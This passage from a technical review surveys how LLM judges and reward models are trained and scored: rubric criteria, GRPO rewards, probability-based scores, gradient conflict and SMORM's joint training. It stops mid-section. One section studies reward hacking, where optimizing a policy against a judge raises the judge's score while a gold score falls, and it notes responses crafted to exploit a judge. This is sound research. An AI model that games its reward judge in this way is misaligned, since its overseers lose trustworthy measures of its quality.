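However, one of the study's comparisons weakens this result. When Kim and colleagues removed the criterion text, the 7B model's correlation on new criteria fell only from 0.847 to 0.745. A judge can therefore predict most of the scores without the criterion, probably because responses that GPT-4 wrote to deserve a 1 tend to be worse in general. On three benchmarks with responses from ordinary chatbots, the 13B model's correlation with GPT-4's grades was only about 0.47. Its scores correlated strongly with those of human graders (0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4),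 but on just 45 responses, none about mathematics or code.

Writing feedback helped the 7B model, whose correlation on new criteria fell to 0.673 without it. Removing the reference answer lowered the correlation more, to 0.626.

### Rewarding the result instead of the wording

Supervised training teaches a judge to copy a teacher's text. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own text and receives a reward for it. Most of the work below uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the judge writes several verdicts on the same input. The advantage of each verdict is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes verdicts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

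A reward for a judge with K criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 5, could have three terms:

R = a·V + b·C + c·F

C = 1 − (|s_1 − t_1| + … + |s_K − t_K|)/(4K)

V is 1 if the judge picks the response that people preferred, and F is 1 if the output has the required format. C measures how close the criterion scores are to their labels.

Suppose one output picks the right response but misses the labelled scores by 2 points on average, so C is 0.5. Another picks the wrong response but misses by 0.4 points, so C is 0.9. Both have a valid format, so F makes no difference. With a = b = 1, the first output earns 1.5 and the second 0.9, so training favors the first, which has the correct verdict. Raising b to 3 changes the rewards to 2.5 and 2.7, so training favors the second, which has the more accurate scores. If b is 0, the criterion scores have no direct effect on the reward.

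*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a case of b = 0. It trains a pairwise judge that first decides whether a task calls for reasoning or is ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For chat, it writes criteria with percentage weights, justifies them, compares the responses and names a winner. The reward is +1 for the right winner and −1 for the wrong one. **This stage doesn't supervise the criteria, their weights or the comparison on each criterion.** A verdict that names the right winner gets the same reward whether its criteria are sensible or absurd. If every verdict in a group is right, all the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing about its criteria from that group.

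RM-R1 learned to choose good criteria mainly in an earlier training stage, by imitating about 8,700 worked judgments from stronger models. In one example, where a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%, and picks the more accurate answer. A version trained without the imitation stage emphasizes relevance and organization, and picks the less accurate answer. No program multiplies these weights by scores, so they may not describe how RM-R1 reached its verdict.

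The instruction to write criteria accounts for only a small part of RM-R1's improvement in accuracy. The original 32B model scored 85.8% on RewardBench, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%. Adding the instruction to write criteria or a solution raised the score to 90.1%, then sorting the tasks raised it to 90.8%, and the imitation stage raised it to 91.4%.

### Paying for closeness as well

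*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with more terms to train judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt names helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, but the judge gives each of two responses only one overall score, from 1 to 10, so training doesn't supervise the separate criteria here either.

The judge gets 1 point for a valid format. It gets 2 more for putting the two scores in the right order and loses 1.5 for the wrong order. If both scores are exact, it gets another 1. If they aren't, it gets 0.6 when the order is right and the two scores are off by a total of at most 2. A correct verdict adds 0.2 if the gap between the judge's scores is at least as large as the gap between the labels. The table shows the rewards when the labels are 8 and 5.

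| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The second and third outputs are each wrong by 1 point, but the one that exaggerates the difference gets a higher reward. The reward therefore pushes the judge toward wide gaps between scores.

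The influence of each term also depends on the rest of the group. In a group of all five outputs, the scores 10 and 1 have an advantage of +0.20, because their order is right and the one wrong verdict lowers the average. Without the last output, the same scores have an advantage of −1.39. Training mostly rewards the right order on difficult pairs, where verdicts differ, but rewards closeness on easy pairs, where every verdict is right and RM-R1 would learn nothing.

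The extra closeness and gap terms seem to help. Removing them lowered the 7B judge's agreement with human labels on one test from 78.3% to 75.8%. The training scores came from GPT-4, so learning to imitate GPT-4's grades apparently also made the judge better at predicting human choices. Adding a reward for longer reasoning left agreement unchanged and lowered F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 75.1 to 71.3.

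Among the judges here trained by reinforcement learning, the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct supervision of separate criteria. It grades answers to questions about images, with about three criteria per question. If a program can check a criterion, such as the time shown on a clock, the judge only extracts the value from the response. For other criteria, it gives a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1. Several stronger models graded the training responses, and the median of their credits is the label. The judge receives one reward for valid format and another for correct results, averaged over the criteria. With four criteria, a mistake on any one of them loses a quarter of the second reward, however important or trivial the criterion is.

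The original model matched the stronger models' labels on 71.7% of criteria. Supervised training raised this to 94.3%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%. So when labels exist for every criterion, learning to imitate them produces most of the gain. The final judge still got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, and on responses written to exploit it, 18.0% of its checks gave undeserved credit.

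### Judges that write their own criteria

Some judges write new criteria for each prompt instead of using a fixed list, because a poem and a database query need different criteria. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* gives the example of DeepSeek-GRM, which learns to write principles before it grades.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, trained one model to write criteria from a prompt alone and another to choose between two responses using such criteria. To make the training data, they showed a language model a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and asked for criteria that explain the preference. These include hard rules, such as a word limit in the prompt, and broader principles, such as sound reasoning. The same model then judged the pair by those criteria, and the researchers kept the criteria only if it chose the preferred response.

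The filter checks only the verdict, so a model that sees both responses can turn an incidental feature of the preferred one, such as a table, into a criterion, and that criterion will pass. The judge also returns no score per criterion, so nobody can check how it applied each one. However, the 8B version predicts preferences much better than the model it started from, averaging 70.1% over ten test sets, compared with 57.7% when the researchers only prompted the original model to write criteria and then judge.

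Auto-Rubric needs no training at all. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, introduced the procedure of proposing, testing and revising criteria that ProbeRM's developers later used. To remove duplicates, the method turns each criterion into a vector and selects the set with the highest coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE/(ε²n))

Here E holds the n vectors as columns, I is the identity matrix, and ε sets how finely the measure distinguishes between vectors. With vectors of length 1 and ε = 0.5, the value Wang and colleagues used for ProbeRM, one criterion has a coding rate of ½ log 5 ≈ 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate unchanged, while adding a criterion at right angles to the first raises it to ½ log 9 ≈ 1.10. The method keeps adding the criterion with the largest gain until the gains become negligible.

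Xie and colleagues obtained about 60 criteria, in five groups, from 70 preference pairs. With these criteria in its prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, which was 6.5 points higher than without them and 2.7 points higher than a reward model trained on 26 million pairs. The researchers conclude that very little data can capture human preferences. But they used the 70 pairs only to select the criteria. The language models learned to write and apply criteria in their earlier training, which the comparison of 70 pairs with 26 million leaves out.

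Amazon's judge for its Nova models returns a score for each criterion. According to AWS's *Rubric Based Judge*, the judge writes criteria and weights for each prompt, then grades both responses on each criterion, either as true or false or on a scale from 1 to 5. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, and a score s from 1 to 5 becomes (s − 1)/4. Each response's overall score is the weighted sum of these values.

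Suppose the weights are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for a yes-or-no check that the code validates its input. Response A gets 5, 3 and false, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.65. Response B gets 4, 4 and true, which gives 0.375 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.80. The margin is −0.15, in favor of B. But the judge outputs its preference separately, and that preference is the official verdict, so A could still win despite its lower score. AWS describes the weighted scores as tools for observation, and a user who reads them as the reasons for the verdict may be misled.

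### Training the writer of the criteria

Two methods from 2026 apply reinforcement learning to the model that writes the criteria. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), that model sees only the prompt, and a fixed judge then scores each response separately. The reward is 1 if the format is valid and the preferred response scores higher, and 0 otherwise. Ties earn nothing, which favors criteria that separate the two responses. The paper treats separating the responses and being faithful to the task as different goals for the criteria, and measures both.

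*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also supervises the weights. Its model writes criteria for emotional-support conversations, grouped into weighted dimensions. Training rewards the model for format, for favoring the preferred response, and for ordering the dimensions correctly by weight. The dimension whose support strategies occur most often in the preferred response should get the highest weight, and a dimension whose strategies don't occur should not outweigh one whose strategies do. The reward doesn't depend on the exact values, so weights of 0.4 and 0.35 are as good as 0.7 and 0.05.

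### One criterion per call or all at once

A judge with ten criteria can score each one in a separate request or all of them in a single request. The generative judge in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores one criterion per request, so a small model doesn't have to write a long structured answer. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) sends the whole list and asks for all the scores in one reply. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sends at most four criteria per request.

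*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two extremes. The study used 1,021 items, such as essays, chatbot replies and conversations, from seven benchmarks with human grades. Pairing the items with their criteria gave 5,003 judgments in nine test sets. Three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) made every judgment both ways.

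Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the text the judges write, and they write reasons and a verdict for every criterion either way. Providers also charge some customers less for text that repeats from one request to the next, which lowered the cost of separate calls for Luna and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure is the least reliable because different companies served its two runs at different prices.

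Neither grading all criteria together nor grading each in a separate call was more accurate overall. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine test sets), only two showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing, both on essays by English learners. Grading all criteria together on those essays raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Without the essays, the differences for all three judges were small and could be chance. Researchers often recommend separate calls to limit the halo effect, but accuracy on individual criteria doesn't measure whether the scores move together.

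### Reading a score from the output

The simplest way to get a score is to take the digit the judge writes. But a language model gives every possible digit a probability before it writes one, and these probabilities contain more information than the digit alone. The table shows a judge's probabilities for two responses.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
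| Response A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.10 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.55 |

If the judge writes the most likely digit, both responses get a 4 and tie. The expected value is the sum of each score times its probability. For A, that is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.10, so A ranks above B. A weakness of this method is that the expected value is 3 both when the judge splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 and when it puts all of it on 3.

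*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* scores each yes-or-no criterion as P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)), using the judge's probabilities for the two answers. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75, while a written "Yes" would count as 1. The prompt ends just before the answer, so the judge writes no reasons. If a judge does reason first, the probabilities may add little because the reasoning has already settled the score.

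Confidence can also help combine several judges' scores. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a language model with rewards from several judges at once. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges, and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, did better than using any one judge on a medical and a scientific benchmark.

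### Judges that return only probabilities

Rao and Callison-Burch mainly study decision models, which read an item and its criteria and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing anything. They tested TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned version of an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of judgments that matched the human grade exactly. Each decision model's judgment was the answer it gave the highest probability, and the language models judged one criterion at a time. The last column shows how often one human rater matched the rounded average of the others.

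| Test set | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 | – |
| Medical replies (HealthBench) | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 | – |
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 51.4 |
| Dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
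| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 | – |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 55.4 |
| Dialogue replies (USR-TC) | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Dialogue replies (USR-PC) | 56.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 72.6 |

Jev was significantly better than the language models in four of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in four. The Decider was better in eight and worse in five. Jev made all 5,003 judgments for about 6 cents. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much when judging one criterion at a time, and 16 to 182 times as much when judging all criteria together.

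Some of these accuracies are less impressive than they look, because very simple rules also score well. On HelpSteer2, giving every response the same score is right 60.0% of the time. Only the Decider does better, and its training data included HelpSteer2 labels. On LFQA, a rule that uses only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer reaches 68.1% accuracy.

The study also compared the most likely answer with the expected value rounded to the nearest level. For Jev, the expected value was significantly better on four of the seven test sets with graded scales and never significantly worse. For the Decider, it was better on two and worse on two. Rounding removes the small differences that break ties, so this comparison doesn't show which method ranks responses better.

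Written reasoning did not make the judges' errors independent. Rao and Callison-Burch collected Jev's 12 most confident errors from each test set with graded scales, and 96.0% of the language models' verdicts on these repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these language models therefore gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the ideal threshold. The language models had not been trained for this task, so the results don't show that written reasoning is useless in a trained judge such as RM-R1.

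One possible cause is that the criteria given to the judges left out conventions the human raters followed, such as how good an essay must be to earn a 4. Jev and the three language models all graded the essays more harshly than the raters did. The Decider's results fit this explanation less well. It had read the same criteria, but using the expected value, it matched the human grades on 51.0% of essay judgments, almost as often as a human rater did.

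## Does training on several objectives at once help or hurt?

All the criteria share the judge's backbone, so training its weights to score accuracy also changes the clarity score. Sometimes training on one objective improves the judge on another, which researchers call positive transfer. For example, a backbone that learns to detect a missing step in an argument can use that skill to score both accuracy and coverage. Training on one objective can also make the judge worse at another, which is called negative transfer or interference.

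### Gradients that agree and gradients that conflict

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight. Each number is how fast the loss rises as its weight increases. Each training step moves the weights slightly against the gradient. With two objectives, it moves them against the sum of the two gradients.

Suppose a backbone has only two weights and the accuracy loss has gradient (2, 1). The clarity loss has gradient (1, 0) in one case and (−1, 0) in another. The table shows roughly how much each loss changes after one step of size 0.1. In the third row, for example, the accuracy loss changes by −0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) = −0.3.

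| Training step | Combined gradient | Accuracy loss | Clarity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each objective alone | – | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Gradients agree | (3, 1) | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| Gradients conflict | (1, 1) | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Gradients conflict, with projection | (−0.2, 1.4) | −0.10 | −0.02 |

If the gradients agree, both losses fall faster than they would alone. If they conflict, the longer accuracy gradient wins and clarity gets worse.

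Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. In this example the cosine is about −0.89. They note that conflict does no harm by itself, since the combined step still lowers the total loss, here by 0.2. They expect damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss has high curvature. The figures in the table ignore curvature. If the clarity loss has a curvature of 20 along the first weight, the same step adds another ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.1 to that loss, doubling the increase.

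In a judge with regression heads, two criteria with similar heads conflict when the judge scores a response too high on one and too low on the other. This should be rare for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, but these criteria are so similar that training on one adds little to what the judge learns from the other.

### Weighting the losses or editing the gradients

One remedy is to let the model learn how much weight each loss gets. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017) introduced this method in computer vision. For two losses, *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) gives the formula as

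L = L_1/(2σ_1²) + L_2/(2σ_2²) + log(σ_1σ_2)

The model learns σ_1 and σ_2 along with its other weights, and the logarithm keeps them from growing without limit. For a given L_1, the total is lowest when σ_1² = L_1, so the weight on that loss settles near 1/(2L_1), and an objective with large remaining errors gets less weight.

The 2020 survey calls this an advantage when labels are noisy. On HelpSteer2, however, the method would start by giving coherence, one of the noisiest criteria, almost four times the weight of helpfulness, because coherence ratings vary so little.

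Yu and colleagues edit the gradients instead. Their method, PCGrad, leaves gradients that agree unchanged. If two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

g_1′ = g_1 − (g_1 · g_2 / ‖g_2‖²) g_2

In the example, the accuracy gradient becomes (0, 1) and the clarity gradient becomes (−0.2, 0.4). Both losses now fall, as the last row of the table shows, but the total falls by only 0.12 instead of 0.20. At least for small steps, projection keeps the weaker objective from getting worse but slows overall progress. Yu and colleagues prove that projection can lower the total loss more than an ordinary step does when the conflict is strong, the curvature is high and the step is large.

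How often conflicts arise depends on the objectives. Two studies measured them while training language models to write responses. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found frequent conflicts between subject domains. Because these conflicts varied so much across the network, the paper applied projection to each module separately. In *ORPG* (2026), the gradients for usefulness and harmlessness agreed through most of training. Two of the four versions tested had no conflicts, and the full method had an average projection rate of only 6.5%.

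Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test on judges in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on a mixture of five preference datasets, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, assistant conversations, web-based answers and summaries. For each batch, their method, MORE, chooses the loss weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. For the conflicting gradients above, the weights would be 0.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for clarity, giving a combined gradient of (−0.1, 0.3). A step against this gradient would lower both losses equally.

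MORE did not make the judges more accurate. Preference accuracy fell from 72.40% to 72.32% for the largest model and by 0.5 and 0.7 points for two smaller ones. But MORE halved the largest model's calibration error, from 0.0284 to 0.0143. This error is the average gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy, so a well-calibrated judge is right in about 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident.

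Zeng and colleagues also used each judge to pick the best of four responses, then fine-tuned a separate language model on each judge's picks. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on MORE's picks in 45% of comparisons and the other model in 32%. The researchers attribute this result to MORE's better calibration. However, picking the best of four depends only on the order of the scores, so MORE must also have changed some rankings in a way that average accuracy did not reflect.

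MORE balances datasets, each with one preference label per pair, rather than criteria. There seem to be no published tests of uncertainty weighting or PCGrad on a judge's criterion heads. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) suggests a simpler precaution for language models with several heads, which is to include a similar number of examples for every objective in each batch or use the loss weights to make up for the difference.

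### SMORM: preferences and criterion scores in one model

The strongest case for joint training is SMORM, the judge of Zhang and colleagues. It puts two kinds of linear head on one trainable backbone. A preference head gives a response the score r = w · h, and K criterion heads give it the scores s_1, …, s_K. The loss adds a Bradley–Terry term for the first and a regression term for the others:

L = mean over pairs of [−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)] + mean over rated responses of [(s_1 − t_1)² + … + (s_K − t_K)²]

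The preference pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets with no prompts in common, so a developer can add a large, cheap collection of preferences to a small, expensive set of criterion ratings.

The trained judge can score a response in three ways, each with a single pass through the backbone:

- SMORM-F uses only the preference head.
- SMORM-L takes the mean of the criterion heads.
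- SMORM-M averages the scores from the preference head and the criterion heads.

### What the two theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues support the design with a theorem that connects the preference score r with the mean m of the criterion scores. For every response,

m ≥ c·r − ε

where c and ε are constants that are not negative. The main assumption is a positive correlation between preferences and criterion scores. In practice, it means that the criterion heads, averaged over all the preference pairs, must not give rejected responses a higher total than chosen ones. That is plausible for helpfulness and correctness and less so for verbosity, but the condition applies only to the sum.

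They infer that the preference head can guide the criterion heads, because a response with a higher preference score has a higher lower bound on m. But a response with a higher lower bound can still have a lower m. Suppose c = 0.5 and ε = 1. If response A has a preference score of 4 and response B has a score of 2, their criterion averages must be at least 1 and 0, respectively. The actual averages could be 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B, which would rank B above A despite its lower preference score.

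The proof also gives an upper bound, c·r + ε. The two heads are therefore certain to agree on a pair only if the preference scores differ by more than 2ε/c, which is 4 points in this example. Zhang and colleagues report no values for c and ε, so it is unknown how many real pairs meet that condition.

The theorem also doesn't show that joint training helps. Its proof treats the backbone's features as fixed and fits each head to its own labels. The same inequality would hold for heads trained separately on a frozen backbone, where no transfer is possible.

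A second theorem does address joint training. It states that with enough data, both kinds of head make smaller errors when trained together than when trained alone, because each extra label adds information about the shared weights. The argument assumes that the same backbone weights are right for every objective, which rules out interference between objectives.

Whether joint training helps depends on how close the best weights for the different objectives are. Suppose a single shared weight has a best value of 1 for accuracy, and an estimate from the accuracy labels has an average squared error of 0.2. If the best value for clarity is also 1, averaging in an independent and equally noisy estimate from the clarity labels cuts the error to 0.1. If the best value for clarity is 2, the average is around 1.5, and the error for accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.5² = 0.35. Experiments are therefore needed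 to find out whether joint training helps.

### How much SMORM gained

The table compares the mean of the criterion heads after training on criterion scores alone and after joint training. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Backbone and data | RewardBench, alone | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, alone | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 and 40,000 pairs | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
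| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback and 400,000 pairs | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 and 40,000 pairs | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback and 400,000 pairs | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |

Joint training helped in every case, most of all when Mistral learned the criteria only from HelpSteer2's human ratings. But on RewardBench's harder chat questions, the score of the Mistral judge trained with UltraFeedback fell from 65.1% to 61.0%.

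The extra preference pairs used to train the joint judges do not alone explain their gain over the others. Mistral's preference head scored only 68.5% when trained on the same 40,000 pairs without the criterion scores. The joint result was 79.9%, higher than both of the separately trained judges.

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated the effects more cleanly by converting HelpSteer2's own scores into preference pairs, so that joint training used no new ratings. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone, the criterion heads' accuracy on RewardBench rose from 51.3% to 56.8%. The same procedure with UltraFeedback raised it from 50.0% to 56.3%. The extra loss therefore seems to help even without new ratings, but these judges were initially little better than chance. In the HelpSteer2 version, accuracy rose by 19.1 points on reasoning and fell by 5.1 points on ordinary chat.

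The preference head also improved. For the Mistral model, its score rose from 68.5% to 77.8% with 40,000 pairs and from 76.3% to 79.8% with 400,000. It beat the best competing method by much less, 1.4 and 0.3 points respectively.

SMORM's most quoted result is a 7B model's score of 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 88.8% for a 70B judge that Nvidia trained on HelpSteer2. The gap is too small to show that either is better, but the score is impressive for a model a tenth of the size. This version of SMORM combined its criteria scores using a gating network, which sets their weights for each prompt. With a plain mean, the same backbone and data gave 79.9%, so the learned weights apparently added about nine points. An 8B version matched ArmoRM's 90.4%, and a 340B judge from Nvidia reached 92.0%. The paper's comparison table incorrectly lists the 340B judge's average as 93.7% because the entries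 in that row are shifted by one column.

Zhang and colleagues tested only how well the mean of the criterion heads' scores ranks pairs of responses, not whether each score matches human ratings of its own criterion. The preference loss rewards correct ranking, so the mean could rank pairs better even if the coherence score became less accurate.

Their analysis of RM-Bench suggests one source of the improvement. On pairs whose two responses have the same style, the variance of the difference in complexity scores fell from 1.29 to 0.11, and for verbosity it fell from 0.55 to 0.08, so the style scores added less noise to the mean. The correct response's average lead in helpfulness also grew, from 0.08 to 0.43.

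The balance between the two losses matters only at the extremes. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the regression loss. At 0.1 and 1, the criterion heads and the preference head both did better than when trained alone. The criterion heads did slightly worse than when trained alone at 0.01, and so did the preference head at 10.

### Does joint training prevent reward hacking?

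To test for reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues optimized the responses of a small language model, Gemma 2B, against each judge. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses per prompt, and PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) with no penalty for drifting from the original model. A separate 7B reward model provided the gold-standard scores. If the judge's score goes up while the gold score goes down, the optimization has exploited a weakness in the judge.

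In the first setting, the judges were trained on Unified-Feedback, the preference dataset that also supplied the test prompts. When PPO used the ordinary single-score judge, the gold score rose slowly and then fell, while the judge's own score kept rising. In best-of-n sampling with the Gemma-based version of this judge, the gold score also fell as n grew. With SMORM-F and SMORM-M, the gold score rose throughout both tests.

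The second setting used judges trained on a different preference dataset. SMORM again did best, but the single-score judge built on Mistral showed no clear reward hacking either. A stronger backbone seems to reduce reward hacking even without criterion scores.

SMORM-F, which scores without the criterion heads, did about as well as SMORM-M, which uses them. The benefit therefore comes from training on the criteria, and a developer can ignore the criterion heads when scoring.

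Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to compare the PPO-trained models on 500 prompts. With 40,000 training pairs, the model trained against SMORM-F beat the model trained against the single-score judge in 75.7% of comparisons and lost in 23.8%. With 400,000 pairs, it won 71.3% and lost 28.0%.

No people took part in these tests. The gold model was trained on Unified-Feedback, like the judges in the first setting, so it may make the same mistakes. GPT-4o's instructions listed level of detail as one of the things to reward, which could favor longer answers.

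Optimizing a model against the single-score judge raised its responses' scores for complexity and verbosity but lowered their scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Optimizing against SMORM-F raised all five. This further evidence is partly circular, because the scores came from SMORM's own criterion heads, which share a backbone with the preference head that the model was optimized against.

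### Learning criteria together or one after another

An earlier judge, UniEval, lost accuracy when it was trained on several criteria at once. Zhong, Liu and colleagues built it on T5, a Google language model, and described it in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022). UniEval answers one yes-or-no question per criterion, such as whether a summary is coherent, and computes its score from the probabilities of the two answers.

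The training data needed no human ratings. Good examples came from reference texts, and simple rules produced the bad ones. For instance, replacing a sentence with one from a similar summary damaged coherence, and altering facts damaged consistency with the source. Each criterion had 30,000 examples.

The table shows the Spearman correlation with human scores for three ways of training. The first four rows are for summaries.

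| Criterion | Separate models | One model, all together | One model, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.495 | 0.575 |
| Consistency | 0.472 | 0.435 | 0.446 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.419 | 0.449 |
| Relevance | 0.463 | 0.424 | 0.426 |
| Average for summaries | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.474 |
| Average for dialogue | 0.565 | 0.535 | 0.577 |

A single model trained on all criteria together did worse than separate models on every summary criterion and on three of the four dialogue criteria. The sequential version was trained on one criterion at a time, with a small share of the earlier data repeated at each stage. It recovered nearly all of the loss on summaries and slightly beat the separate models on dialogue.

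The recovery was uneven, and training order alone doesn't explain why. On summaries, coherence was trained first and did better than with a separate model, while relevance was trained last and did no better than in the model trained on all criteria at once. But on dialogue, engagingness was trained last and still did better than with a separate model.

Some criteria transferred well because their training data were similar. A model trained only on relevance judged coherence almost as well as the coherence model (0.543 compared with 0.546). The researchers had created the bad examples for both criteria by swapping in sentences from other summaries. A model trained only on consistency, whose bad examples contained altered facts, scored 0.176 on coherence.

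UniEval also shows positive transfer. Zhong and colleagues trained it on related tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, before training it on any criteria. Without that stage, the sequential version's average fell from 0.474 to 0.422 on summaries and from 0.577 to 0.513 on dialogue.

### Training separately and merging the weights

*Prometheus 2* (2024), the successor to Prometheus, avoids joint training in another way. Its developers wanted one generative judge that could both score a single response and choose between two. They trained one copy of a language model on each task and then merged the copies. In the simplest version, every weight in the merged judge is an average of the two:

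θ = α·θ_scoring + (1 − α)·θ_choosing

The final judges use a more elaborate variant of this average. The table compares the methods at two model sizes. The scoring columns give the Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores, and the choosing columns give preference accuracy against human labels, in percent.

| Training | Scoring, Mistral 7B | Choosing, Mistral 7B | Scoring, Mixtral 8x7B | Choosing, Mixtral 8x7B |
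|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one task only | 0.539 | 72.6 | 0.625 | 75.4 |
| On both tasks together | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Separately, then merged | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Joint training hurt scoring and made almost no difference to choosing. Merging gave the best results on both tasks at both model sizes. The paper reports two values, 0.617 and 0.659, for the merged 7B judge on one of the three scoring tests. With the lower value, the judge's average would still be 0.610.

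This gain apparently comes from merging judges that learned two different tasks. When the developers instead merged two 7B judges that had learned the same task from different random starting points, scoring fell to 0.517 and choosing to 72.2%. But the scoring judge and the choosing judge trained on the same thousand or so criteria, so *Prometheus 2* doesn't show whether merging an accuracy judge with a clarity judge would work.

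SMORM and Prometheus 2 both train on scores and pairwise preferences, but joint training helped SMORM and hurt Prometheus 2. One possible reason is that SMORM has a separate head for each kind of label, while Prometheus 2 produces every verdict through the same output layer. Another is that the researchers measured different things. Joint training barely changed how well Prometheus 2 picked the better response, but it made the model less accurate at reproducing scores, which Zhang and colleagues did not test for SMORM.

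Zhang and colleagues published the SMORM paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but nobody seems to have independently replicated its results yet. ProbeRM offers little evidence on whether training on several objectives helps or hurts, because its five heads were trained on a frozen backbone and added only 0.6 points over a single head.

In the most relevant new result, *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a judge of image edits on preferences and language at the same time, and the judge beat the best earlier one by 3.6% overall on an image-editing benchmark. Because the comparison is with other judges, it doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar combination for text, adding a text-generation loss to a reward model. Its RewardBench score ranged from about 45% to 65%, depending on the weight of that loss, and never beat that of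 the same model trained on preferences alone.

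## Do the separate scores measure separate qualities?

A judge with five heads, or one prompted with five criteria, produces five scores, but together they may carry little more information than a single score. Researchers usually start by checking how strongly the scores correlate.

### Why correlated scores are ambiguous

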